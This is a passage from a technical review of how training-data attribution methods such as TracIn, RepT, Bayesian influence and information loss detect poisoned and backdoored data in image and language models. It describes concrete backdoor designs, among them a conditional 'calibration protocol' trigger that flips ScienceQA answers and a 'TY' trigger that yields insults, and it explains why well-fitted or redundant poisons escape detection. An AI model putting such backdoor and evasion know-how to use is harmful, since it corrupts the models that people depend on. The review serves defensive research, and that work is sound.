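A developer may also lack the cut-offs used in these experiments. AUPRC doesn't require a cut-off because it measures the whole ranking, but deleting data does. Hammoudeh and Lowd started theirs at between two and four robust deviations above the median, depending on the attack. Delta-Influence also needs a threshold for how far a score must fall. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect has no obvious way to choose these values.

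The full version of GAS also needs checkpoints from throughout training. For the four attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd saved three or five checkpoints in each pass through the data and computed every training example's gradient at each checkpoint. Scoring a query therefore took three to five times as many gradients as training the model did. The investigator can reuse the training gradients for several queries. A developer who kept only the final model can still compute a version of GAS from that one checkpoint, but Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using it only for a coarse first ranking of suspicious inputs, followed by a second pass with all the checkpoints.

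Hammoudeh and Lowd used small datasets and small images (CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels). Their largest model, the text model, has 125 million parameters. But GAS held up fairly well against an attacker who designed the clean-label poisons to evade it.

Rarity is a more serious limit. Poison made up between 0.2% and 10% of the training data in Hammoudeh and Lowd's and K and Søgaard's tests of image classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that their method may fail at the upper end, because poisons that make up a tenth of the data are too common to stand out. When poison is rare, the problem is false alarms. In the text attack, GAS deleted almost all of the 50 poisons, along with 13 clean sentences, or about 0.02% of the clean data. If it kept that false-alarm rate and found all 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 100 million, it would also flag about 20,000 clean documents, so only about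 1.2% of the documents it flagged would be poisoned.

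## Can attribution find poisoned data in language models?

A poisoned picture has one label, but a poisoned document may contain hundreds of tokens, only one of which the attacker changed. The model's bad output may also be a long answer with one wrong word. Attribution therefore has to link a small part of one text to a small part of another. Most direct tests come from one group at Singapore Management University, which fine-tuned language models on at most 5,000 examples, some of them known to be poisoned.

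### Early doubts about influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs with different numbers of ordinary ones and fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for a harmful output was one of the 20. On Llama 2, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time when half of the training set was harmful, but at most 7.3% of the time when 8% was harmful, which is no better than guessing. Representation similarity did so about 98% of the time in both cases.

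That comparison overstates how well representation similarity works, because its first choice was much better than the rest of its ranking. In the 8% setting, its top 20 included only about half of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral, the other model. Representation similarity also did best on backdoors. With five trigger phrases in the data, its first choice had the same trigger as the query at least 95% of the time, compared with 16% to 43% for the gradient-based methods.

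Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures. Damping can reduce the influence function to little more than a gradient dot product. Fine-tuning may stop before the model converges. Changes in the weights also may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning data moved the weights by about the same distance, but only the harmful data made the model give harmful answers. This last argument is weak because influence functions also depend on the direction of a change, and two changes of equal size can point in different directions.

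More recent work also raises doubts about attribution. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on four models, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples had much larger effects. Attribution may work better for poison, because a model learns a backdoor only from the poisoned examples, whereas it could learn to decline questions from many parts of its training.

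### A backdoor with harmless triggers

In the 2024 backdoor test, a method could succeed just by matching the trigger. Li and colleagues removed this shortcut in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026). They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a set of science questions with explanations. The trigger was a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, but it worked only if the question was also labelled as part of a "Review Set".

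The training data included 500 poisoned examples with the trigger, the "Review Set" label and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger but a "Practice Set" label and the right answer. The other 4,000 had no trigger. The poisoned examples kept their correct explanations. One response explains that a mug is not a living thing and then chooses the mug as the living thing. The attacker changed only one letter of that response. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer to 81% of Review Set questions with the trigger, and was about 94% accurate when either the trigger or the Review Set label was missing.

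The queries were triggered questions with the attacker's answers. Li and colleagues attributed four measures of the model's behaviour: its loss on the whole response, its loss on the explanation alone, the answer letter's *logit* (the model's raw score for that letter), and the margin between this logit and the highest logit among the other answer letters. The AUPRCs are averaged over three training runs, and a random ranking scores about 0.10.

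| Method | Whole response | Explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gradient similarity, one checkpoint | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

LESS is a gradient method that researchers developed to choose fine-tuning data.

With the answer logit, TracIn's top 500 examples included 84% of the poison and almost none of the harmless trigger examples. When Li and colleagues deleted these 500 and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell from 81% to about 5%, the same as when they deleted exactly the 500 poisoned examples. The TracIn deletion left about 80 poisoned examples in the data, evidently too few to sustain the backdoor. Deleting the top 500 from TRAK or single-checkpoint gradient similarity left the success rate near 80%.

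Chance also affected the removal tests. LESS with the whole-response loss found 11% of the poison, about as much as random selection, yet removing the examples it selected lowered the average attack success rate to 62%, with large differences between runs. With only three per method, one unusual retraining run can make a poor ranking look useful.

The results also depended on the model. TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack succeeded only 49% of the time. On Llama, the other three gradient methods scored between 0.41 and 0.45, and representation similarity scored highest at 0.63.

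### Choosing the behaviour to attribute

Li and colleagues argue that changing the measure of behaviour changes the question an attribution score answers. They define the influence of a training example z on a query q as

I(q, z) = average of [B(q; θ_z) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ is the trained model, θ_z is the model after some change to z, and B is the behaviour being measured. The definition also depends on the change made to z (such as deleting it or giving it more weight) and on how the model is then updated (such as full retraining or a single step).

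In the ScienceQA backdoor, the loss over the whole response covers several sentences of correct explanation and one wrong answer letter. Clean examples teach the model to write such explanations, so they should score highly for that behaviour. Only the poisoned examples teach it to choose the wrong letter after the trigger, and the answer logit isolates that choice.

A second experiment shows the same effect in both directions. Its training data had 500 examples with wrong answer letters and 500 with explanations copied from other questions. The answer logit and margin gave AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94 for finding the wrong letters, while the explanation loss gave at most 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the copied explanations. Gradient similarity, for example, scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer margin. An investigator therefore has to decide which part of the output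 is wrong before computing any scores, which is easy for a multiple-choice answer but harder for a page of subtly misleading advice.

The query must also contain both the trigger and the wrong answer. TracIn's score fell from 0.87 to 0.31 when Li and colleagues paired the wrong answer with a question that had no trigger. It fell to 0.06, below chance, when they paired a question containing the trigger with the correct answer.

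No single measure is best for every attribution method. On mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered an influence function's from 0.54 to 0.42. Researchers can choose the best measure after seeing the results because they know which examples are bad. A developer who doesn't know this would have to delete each method's top-ranked examples and retrain to compare them.

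### RepT and the harmless-trigger problem

*Representation gradient tracing*, or RepT, combines representation similarity with information about the response. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give each training example and each query a signature made of two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the hidden state (the layer's internal activations) at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state would have to change to make the response more likely. A training example's score for a query is the cosine similarity between their signatures.

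RepT uses the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before it, measured on a small set of examples. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one.

Li and colleagues tested RepT on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. They poisoned 5% of them by putting "TY" before the instruction and an insult in the response. RepT's AUPRC was 1.000 on all three models, while no other method scored above 0.12. But every example with the trigger was poisoned, so a text search for "TY" would probably have worked just as well. The test cannot show whether RepT detects harm or only the trigger.

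RepT also scored between 0.93 and 1.00 at finding harmful answers and planted factual errors. The factual errors were all about silver or Canada, so matching the topic would have been a large part of finding them.

The conditional-backdoor study tested plain representation similarity, though not RepT, and found an AUPRC of 0.49 on Qwen3-8B. The method's top 500 examples were 49% poisoned, 21% harmless with the trigger and 30% clean. If it had responded only to the trigger, it would have selected poisoned and harmless trigger examples equally often, so it must also have responded to some of the context. Still, it flagged harmless trigger examples at twice the random rate. It also gave the same ranking whether the query had the attacker's answer or the correct one, because it ignores the response.

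Harmful text raises a similar problem. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test after adding examples of safe refusals to harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, these refusals lowered the AUPRC of representation similarity from 0.99 to 0.59 and of LESS from 0.63 to 0.37. The AUPRC of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe content, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. But a content classifier would be little help with the ScienceQA poison, because choosing a mug doesn't look unsafe.

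RepT's gradient could in principle separate poison from harmless triggers, because it depends on the response. In 2026, Li and colleagues weighted representation similarity by how the outputs of both the training example and the query affected the model. This raised the AUPRC for wrong answer letters from 0.10 to 0.98. But RepT takes its gradient at the first token of the response, and the ScienceQA responses all begin with "Explanation" and have the altered letter at the end. At the model's last layer, the gradient at the first token depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so it contains no information about the altered letter. The gradient at an earlier layer might contain some, because the model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones.

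The relative size of the two parts matters too. Write H and g for the hidden state and gradient of one example, and H′ and g′ for those of the other. The score is

(H·H′ + g·g′) / (√(‖H‖² + ‖g‖²) · √(‖H′‖² + ‖g′‖²))

If the hidden states have length 10 and the gradients have length 0.1, the gradients can change the score by only about 0.0001, which makes RepT almost the same as plain representation similarity. The gradients improved results in Li and colleagues' tests, so they were not negligible there. But a model that fits its poisoned examples very well would have small gradients. RepT also still needs to be tested with harmless triggers.

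### Is the low-loss penalty enough to explain the failures?

The low-loss penalty explains part of the ScienceQA results. TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints, did far better than the same kind of score computed from a single checkpoint. Llama-3.1-8B learned the backdoor less well, and the other gradient methods did almost as well as TracIn on it, which fits this explanation.

LESS's scores of about 0.2 are harder to explain. According to Li and colleagues, LESS adjusts each training gradient as the Adam training algorithm would, then compares gradients by cosine similarity. This normalisation should cancel any penalty that shrinks an example's whole gradient. The conditional-backdoor study does not specify how it implemented LESS, but if it followed this description, the ordinary low-loss penalty cannot account for the scores. Low loss on the training examples also cannot explain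 why TracIn's score rose from 0.48 to 0.87, because the training gradients stayed the same and only the query's behaviour changed.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a form of the penalty that normalising a whole document does not remove. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. For each token,

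gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(p / (1 − p)). A token that the model predicts confidently therefore adds little to the document's gradient, even if it is the token that matters.

Suppose a poisoned document has one decisive token with p = 0.99 and 100 ordinary tokens with p = 0.5. Assume that all log-odds gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the query matches only the decisive token. With cross-entropy, the decisive token's gradient shrinks to 0.01 while the document's gradient has length 5, so its cosine similarity to the query is 0.002. A clean document with 101 ordinary tokens, one of which has a 5% overlap with the query, scores 0.005 and ranks higher. Cosine similarity normalises each document's gradient as a whole, so it doesn't correct the imbalance between tokens within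 a document. Using log-odds instead of cross-entropy raises the poisoned document's score to 0.10 and leaves the clean one at 0.005.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, which they taught made-up facts, such as functions that always return the same value. Each fact appeared in up to 50 differently worded documents, and some datasets included distractors that resembled the query but described irrelevant functions. In one dataset with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds alone raised this to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. So the gradient dot product failed partly because the model's predictions were confident and partly because many other tokens diluted the few important ones.

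Repetition also hurt accuracy, as expected from masking. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document but less than 10% when each had 50, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. These tests used facts rather than backdoors, but a whole-document score could miss a token like the decisive letter in the ScienceQA poison. Keyword search did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. When a bad output follows an unusual string, an investigator should therefore search the training data for that string before computing any gradients.

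### Starting from a few unsafe examples

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens in a long harmful answer are ordinary and dilute the signal from the few unsafe ones. Their method, DABUF, tries to avoid this by changing the query. For long answers, a safety classifier picks out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, and people remove the false alarms. DABUF then scores every training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the combined gradient of the confirmed unsafe examples. For short outputs, such as those showing gender bias, it uses the model's output directly as the query.

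In one test, Pan and colleagues added 97 unsafe examples and 127 safe refusals to 41,573 ordinary conversations, so about 0.2% of the data was unsafe. They report that their detection method, DABUF, improved the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over existing detectors by up to 7.5% on data of this kind and 44.1% on gender bias. They also report that removing the examples it flagged made retrained models safer.

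*DATE-LM*, which shares two authors with DABUF, is less favourable to this approach. When the data included refusals, LESS, whose score closely resembles DABUF's, scored between 0.37 and 0.52, compared with 0.82 for WildGuard. DABUF also needs a classifier to recognize some of the poison as unsafe, so it can extend a partial find but can't find a backdoor whose examples all look harmless.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for text-summarization models that works in the opposite order. It first selects the 20% of training examples with the largest influence on 1,000 clean documents, then examines their meaning. This assumes that poisoned examples have unusually large influence, which may be wrong if the model fits them well or if many similar examples mask one another's influence.

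### Evidence at pretraining scale

The largest model in these tests with known poison is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others unchanged. On average, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% of LESS's. Each method took about five hours.

RepT saves much more time when fine-tuning changes every weight. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 26 minutes. A full gradient for one example takes up 25.1 gigabytes, compared with 14 kilobytes for a RepT signature. At RepT's speed on those 5,000 examples, 100 million examples of similar length would take about a year on one graphics processor, which a large developer could easily afford. But pretraining documents seldom have a prompt and a response, so it's unclear where in them RepT should take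 its signature. Li and colleagues say that corpora of trillions of tokens remain a "substantial engineering challenge".

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scored the influence of ordinary pretraining data on the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters, but that data contained no known poisoned examples.

*STRIDE* (2026) checks accuracy more directly, using 256 random subsets of the training data to measure real effects. The models had 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and the largest was pretrained on 18.2 billion tokens. On that model, TracIn's linear datamodeling score was only 0.11, and two other methods, LoGra and AirRep, were too slow to finish. The STRIDE method was more accurate than its rivals and more than ten times faster than the best of them. However, results on random subsets are weak evidence of how well a method would rank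 a few hundred planted documents.

None of these studies planted documents in a pretraining corpus and then tried to find them using attribution. The gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues trained would suit such a test because the poisoned documents are known and the bad output is obvious.

Success on a fine-tuning set would not guarantee success there, because the clean data is much larger. The Alpaca test had 4,750 clean examples. Even if a method ranked every poisoned example above all of them, we could be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.06%, which allows up to about 630 false alarms in a million clean documents.

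Checking the result would also be expensive. Graf and colleagues point out that repairing a model with poisoned pretraining data may require retraining it from scratch. Researchers can repeat the removal test for every method on a ScienceQA model, but a developer checking pretraining data would have to pay for a new pretraining run each time.

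## Do Bayesian attribution methods find poison better?

An ordinary influence function scores training examples using one set of trained weights. Another training run on the same data would produce different weights and often different scores. Bayesian methods instead use a probability distribution over weights, the *posterior*, which favours weights that fit the training data well. The *Bayesian influence function* measures how a training example's loss and the suspicious behaviour vary together across this distribution. *Information loss* measures how much less certain a model would be about the suspicious input without some of its training data.

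### Influence as a covariance

Give each training example a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and let φ(θ) be the prior, the distribution over the model's weights θ before seeing any data. The posterior is

p(θ) = exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(θ)) φ(θ) / Z

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected behaviour E[f] is the average of f(θ) over this distribution.

Increasing βᵢ makes the numerator fall at a relative rate of ℓᵢ(θ), and makes Z fall at a relative rate of E[ℓᵢ]. The probability of θ therefore changes at the rate −(ℓᵢ(θ) − E[ℓᵢ]) p(θ), and

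dE[f]/dβᵢ = −E[f · (ℓᵢ − E[ℓᵢ])] = −Cov(f, ℓᵢ)

The influence of an example is thus the negative covariance between its loss and the behaviour. If the weight settings that fit a document unusually well also make the gibberish unusually probable, the document has positive influence on the gibberish. The formula needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

### Bayesian influence is not automatically robust

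Suppose we estimate an unknown mean μ from n values with normal noise of variance 1 and a flat prior. The posterior for μ is a normal distribution centred on the sample average z̄, with variance 1/n. The loss on a value z is (z − μ)²/2, which is μ²/2 − zμ plus a constant. The covariance of μ with μ²/2 is z̄/n, and its covariance with −zμ is −z/n. The Bayesian influence of z on the mean is therefore

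−Cov(μ, (z − μ)²/2) = (z − z̄)/n

The classical influence is the same, because giving z extra weight moves a weighted average at the rate (z − z̄)/n. In the list 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, the influence of the 9 is 0.8. Replacing it with 900 gives the new value an influence of about 143, and a larger value would have more. A loss that levels off for distant values would limit both the Bayesian and the classical influence. Attackers can also target Bayesian inference itself, which is the subject of *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026).

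Kreer and colleagues also use a normalised score, the correlation between the two quantities, because examples whose loss varies a lot can dominate the raw covariances. With its sign reversed, the correlation in this example is

(z − z̄) / √((z − z̄)² + 1/(2n))

The score can never exceed 1, but it soon stops distinguishing large outliers from very large ones. In the original list, the 6 scores 0.95 and the 9 scores 0.997. A replacement value of 900 scores 1.000000 to six decimal places, and so does 9,000. The limit also doesn't prevent an outlier from changing the other scores. With 900 in the list, the score of the 6 falls from 0.95 to almost −1, because the 900 raises the average far above 6.

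The correlation is more informative in a model with many weights, where two losses are strongly correlated only if they depend on the weights in much the same way.

### Sampling near the trained model

The full posterior of a neural network is too complicated to sample, so Kreer and colleagues use a *local* version. They multiply the posterior by exp(−γ‖θ − θ̂‖²/2), which favours weights near θ̂, the trained weights of the model under investigation. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to θ̂.

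They draw the samples with noisy gradient steps, a procedure known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from θ̂, each step changes the weights to

θ − (ε/2) [N·g(θ) + γ(θ − θ̂)] + noise

Here g is the average gradient on a small random batch of training data, N sets the weight given to the data, and the noise is normal with variance ε. The gradient term keeps the model good at its task, the γ term pulls it back towards θ̂, and the noise moves it randomly. At each step, the investigator records the loss on every training example and on the query. An example's score is the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across these steps.

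This score is closely related to the damped influence function. If the total loss is roughly quadratic near θ̂, the samples follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Over small distances, f and ℓᵢ change in proportion to their gradients, so their covariance is approximately

∇fᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

This is the classical formula with the sign reversed and γ as the damping. The Bayesian score also includes higher-order terms that depend on how f and ℓᵢ curve.

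The method works at any checkpoint, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses it to follow influence through training. This could help with poison, since gradient methods often find it more easily at early checkpoints. But Luo and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute size of scores from different checkpoints, because the sampled distribution changes with the checkpoint. Instead, they compare two versions of the same training example at each checkpoint.

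### The low-loss penalty

The higher-order terms could help to find poison that a model fits well. In a linear model with squared errors, the covariance between the query's loss and a training example's loss is exactly

e_q · e_z · c + c²/2

where e_q and e_z are the model's errors on the query and the training example, and c is the covariance between its outputs on the two inputs. The first term is the classical influence, apart from its sign, and it shrinks with the error on the training example. The second term contains no errors, so even a perfectly fitted poison gets some credit.

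In the ridge regression, a clean example with a trace of the trigger feature outranked all 50 poisons. The table gives the clean example's score divided by each poison's score, so a ratio above 1 means the clean example ranks first. The query is the loss on an input that contains only the trigger and has the attacker's label.

| Score | No pull (γ = 0) | Strong pull (γ = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence | 1.03 | 2.07 |
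| Bayesian covariance | 0.04 | 1.81 |
| Bayesian correlation | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Without the pull, the Bayesian covariance ranks the poisons first by a wide margin. A strong pull makes c small and c² far smaller, so the advantage disappears. Kreer and colleagues used values of γ between 300 and 50,000, but the same value can have a very different effect in a large network. The correlation ranks the poisons first with or without a strong pull, largely because it divides the covariance by how much each loss varies, as cosine similarity divides by the length of each gradient.

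The Bayesian covariance does not solve masking. In a linear model, if the query is the model's output instead of its loss, the second term is zero and the Bayesian and classical scores are identical. The scores of 50 identical poisons therefore still add up to far less than the effect of deleting all 50 together.

### Accuracy, cost and sampling problems

Kreer and colleagues tested the local method on CIFAR-10 by retraining a network with about 2 million weights on 100 random subsets of the data. Its linear datamodeling score was close to EK-FAC's, slightly higher when the dataset was small and slightly lower when it was large. Both scored higher than TRAK and the gradient dot product, though TRAK ran without its usual averaging over several models. The scores varied so much between random seeds that Kreer and colleagues question either the benchmark or the ability of influence functions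 to capture real effects.

The local Bayesian method did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. Its best score from a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient dot product. Kreer and colleagues blame immature sampling methods and expect better ones to close the gap.

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge problems with the sampling. The usual guarantee that noisy gradient steps settle into the intended distribution may not hold for neural networks, and nobody has a principled way to choose N and γ. Those choices also help define the quantity that the method measures, so more computing power cannot correct a bad choice. Once the loss had settled, the results were stable over a wide range of settings on CIFAR-10, but not on the language model. EK-FAC and the Bayesian method also sometimes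 gave opposite results, such as on whether pictures of oranges helped or hurt an image classifier's prediction on a lemon. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, since pictures of oranges could help a model recognise fruit while making it harder to tell one fruit from another.

Which method is faster depends on the job. The Bayesian method took about five times as long as EK-FAC on the CIFAR-10 network. On the largest language models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster, because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the curvature. But that test scored only 400 training passages against 18 queries and did not measure accuracy.

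The advantage would reverse in a search through a large dataset, because the Bayesian method runs the model on every training example at every sampled setting of the weights. With 2,000 samples, as in the speed test, a million documents would take 2 billion forward passes. EK-FAC needs one gradient per document, which takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so scoring the same documents would take less than 1/500 of the compute. Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and about 3 billion parameters as the method's current limits in their conference slides, but the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment was trained on about 12 billion tokens.

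Sampling noise is another problem when poison is rare. With 2,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation for an unrelated document has a standard deviation of about 0.022. Among a million such documents, about 230 would have an estimated correlation above 0.078 by chance, nearly as many as the 250 poisons in a successful gibberish attack. Samples from successive noisy steps are not independent, so the real error would be larger.

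### No direct test on known poison

No published study appears to have tested whether the local Bayesian influence function can find known poisoned examples in a training set. Kreer and colleagues did not try it, and Luo and colleagues used the method to study how rewriting a response changes its influence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) comes closest, adapting the method to flag suspicious inputs without using the training data.

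Keenan and colleagues give one reason for optimism. They argue that a backdoor must depend mainly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would probably reveal it. Sampled weights vary most in those directions, so the losses on poisons and on a triggered query might rise and fall together. They also observe that losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary unusually strongly, which can dominate the covariance, so they use the correlation instead by default.

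The method could also be suited to finding poisons in which only one token matters, like the altered answer letters in the ScienceQA experiment. The same samples give the influence of every training token on every query token, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate calculation for each token. Kreer and colleagues showed that these scores link words to their translations and synonyms, but did not show that the scores can find a planted token.

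*f-INE* (2025) describes a non-Bayesian method, based on hypothesis testing, that also allows for the randomness of training. To test it on poison, the researchers added biased instructions about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set, then ranked the whole set by influence on the model's answers about him. More than 60% of the biased instructions were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. An investigator would still have to read a fifth of the dataset and would miss more than a third of the poison.

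### Information loss

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, start from uncertainty instead of loss. They approximate the trained network with a linear model, as TRAK does, and calculate the variance v of its output on the query. The information loss of a set S is

½ log (v without S / v with all the data)

A set of training examples scores high if removing it would make the model much less certain about the query. The score is computed for the whole set at once, so it can capture the joint effect of redundant examples. In the ridge regression with 50 identical poisons, the variance of the trigger's weight is 1/51 with all the data and 1 without the poisons. The 50 poisons together therefore have an information-loss score of ½ log 51, or about 1.97. Each poison alone scores about 0.01, so the individual scores add up to only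 about 0.5.

An investigator still has to find the right set. Tailor and colleagues use a greedy search that removes one example at a time, and masking can make it pick the wrong examples. If the query contains both the trigger and the ordinary feature found in five clean examples, removing one of those clean examples increases the information loss almost 80 times as much as removing one poison, so the search picks all five clean examples before any poison.

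Their second score, *information gain*, avoids this problem because it measures how much uncertainty a set would remove if it were the only training data, so the other 49 poisons cannot make the first one look redundant. With the same query, a greedy search picks five poisons and five clean examples in its first ten choices, and only poisons after that. Information gain is also easier to compute at scale, because an approximate version turns each step into a similarity search in a database. An index of 100 million documents would take up about 1.6 terabytes at 4,096 numbers per document, the size they used for images.

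### The CIFAR-10 backdoor test

Tailor and colleagues tested their scores on a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes had its own trigger, a small black-and-white pattern in the bottom right corner. They added each trigger to 50 pictures of its class and relabelled those pictures as the next class, so 1% of the training set was poisoned. The attack almost always succeeded. For each of 100 test pictures with a trigger, a method had to find the 50 poisoned pictures with the same trigger. The table shows the share of those 50 that appeared in each method's top 50, and whether the score depends on how well the model fits the training example.

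| Method | Recall in the top 50 | Depends on training error |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | No |
| Representation similarity | 0.985 | No |
| Information gain | 0.974 | No |
| EK-FAC | 0.058 | Yes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | Yes |
| TRAK | 0.009 | Yes |
| Random | 0.011 | No |

Information loss found essentially all the poison, while TRAK did no better than chance. But representation similarity, which is not Bayesian, missed fewer than one of the 50 poisons on average. The successful methods, unlike the failures, do not use the training error. The low-loss penalty probably explains the difference, because every method used only the final checkpoint, when the model probably fitted the poisons very well.

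The test cannot show how much the Bayesian part adds, because it left out gradient methods that correct for the penalty, such as Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS. Tailor and colleagues show that, in a model with one output, an older normalised influence function also stops depending on the training error, but they left it out of the comparison too. They also prove that when they assume very noisy data, both of their scores become proportional to a sum of squared similarities between output gradients, which makes the method a similarity search in that case.

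The search was also easier than finding 1% poison among 50,000 pictures, because each search covered only the training pictures with the query's label, or about 5,000 candidates. Tailor and colleagues kept this set-up from an earlier experiment. The random recall of 0.011 fits 5,000 candidates, since a random search of all 50,000 would score about 0.001.

That earlier experiment used clean data. The researchers deleted up to 1,200 pictures chosen for each query and retrained the network to see whether its prediction changed. TRAK did nearly as well as their own methods on CIFAR-10 in that experiment, but it found less than 1% of the planted poison in the backdoor test. The researchers did not retrain the backdoored network without the retrieved pictures, so the backdoor test measures how well a method finds poison, not whether deleting what it finds stops the attack.

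A drawback of these scores is that they ignore the training label as well as the training error. A correctly labelled picture with the trigger would get the same information loss as an identical picture with the attacker's label. In the CIFAR-10 test, every training picture with a trigger was poisoned. The ScienceQA experiment also included harmless examples with the trigger, and representation similarity wrongly flagged many of them.

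## Can attribution help before anyone has seen the model misbehave?

Tracing needs an example of the misbehavior as its query, and a developer who has just trained a model on bought data has none. Ordinary test inputs are poor substitutes. In the ridge regression, all 50 poisons score exactly zero for an input without the trigger feature, because they don't affect any weight that the input uses.

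The developer can still search the training data for examples that influence themselves or one another in unusual ways. If the model is already in use, the developer can also search the inputs it has received, since an attacker may have used the trigger without anyone noticing.

### Self-influence

*Self-influence* is the influence of a training example on its own loss. It estimates how much worse the model would do on the example if it had not trained on it. Apart from constant factors,

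self-influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A high score suggests that the model had to memorise the example, because little else in the data supports it. This is often true of mislabelled pictures, and might also be true of a single poisoned example with the wrong label.

Poisons in a group do not have high self-influence, because each one helps the model fit the others. With n identical poisons in the ridge regression, the error on each is 1/(n + 1) and the curvature along the trigger's weight is n + 1, so each poison's self-influence is 1/(n + 1)³. A lone poison scores 1/8, as does a clean example with a feature that no other example shares, but each of 50 poisons scores about 0.0000075. A developer reading down a list ranked by self-influence would see all the one-of-a-kind clean examples before any poisons. Starting from the bottom doesn't help either, because a clean example that shares its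 feature with 5,000 others scores far lower than the poisons.

Real networks also fit backdoor poison very well. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They did not measure self-influence, but low loss would reduce the poisons' self-influence scores too. Adding up scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn does, may not help much, because the poisons would get most of their score from the first few passes, while a difficult clean image would keep adding to its score throughout training.

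A developer could instead flag the examples whose loss falls fastest. Li and colleagues found this ineffective on its own. Some poisons can have a high loss even when the poisons' average loss is low, and several attacks still work with only 50 or 100 poisons. Later in training, many clean examples have a low loss too. Their defence pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. Poisons tend to fall below that level anyway, so the defence sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, then trains the model to unlearn them. They report that this works even when half of the data is poisoned, so it can repair a model without identifying most of the poisons.

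### Influence between training examples

Poisons support one another, which lowers each one's self-influence but might also make the group easier to find. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats every training example as a point in a graph and connects each pair by a line, weighted by the average influence that the two examples have on the model's outputs for each other. Poisons all teach the same link between trigger and label, so Sun and colleagues expect them to form a dense group joined by heavy lines.

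The search looks for the group of a given size with the highest average weight. Without a fixed size, the best group would be the two examples with the heaviest line between them. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the developer knows how many poisons there are, or can tune the number on other data. Finding the best group exactly takes too much computation for large datasets, so they use approximations. The more successful one starts with every example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average weight.

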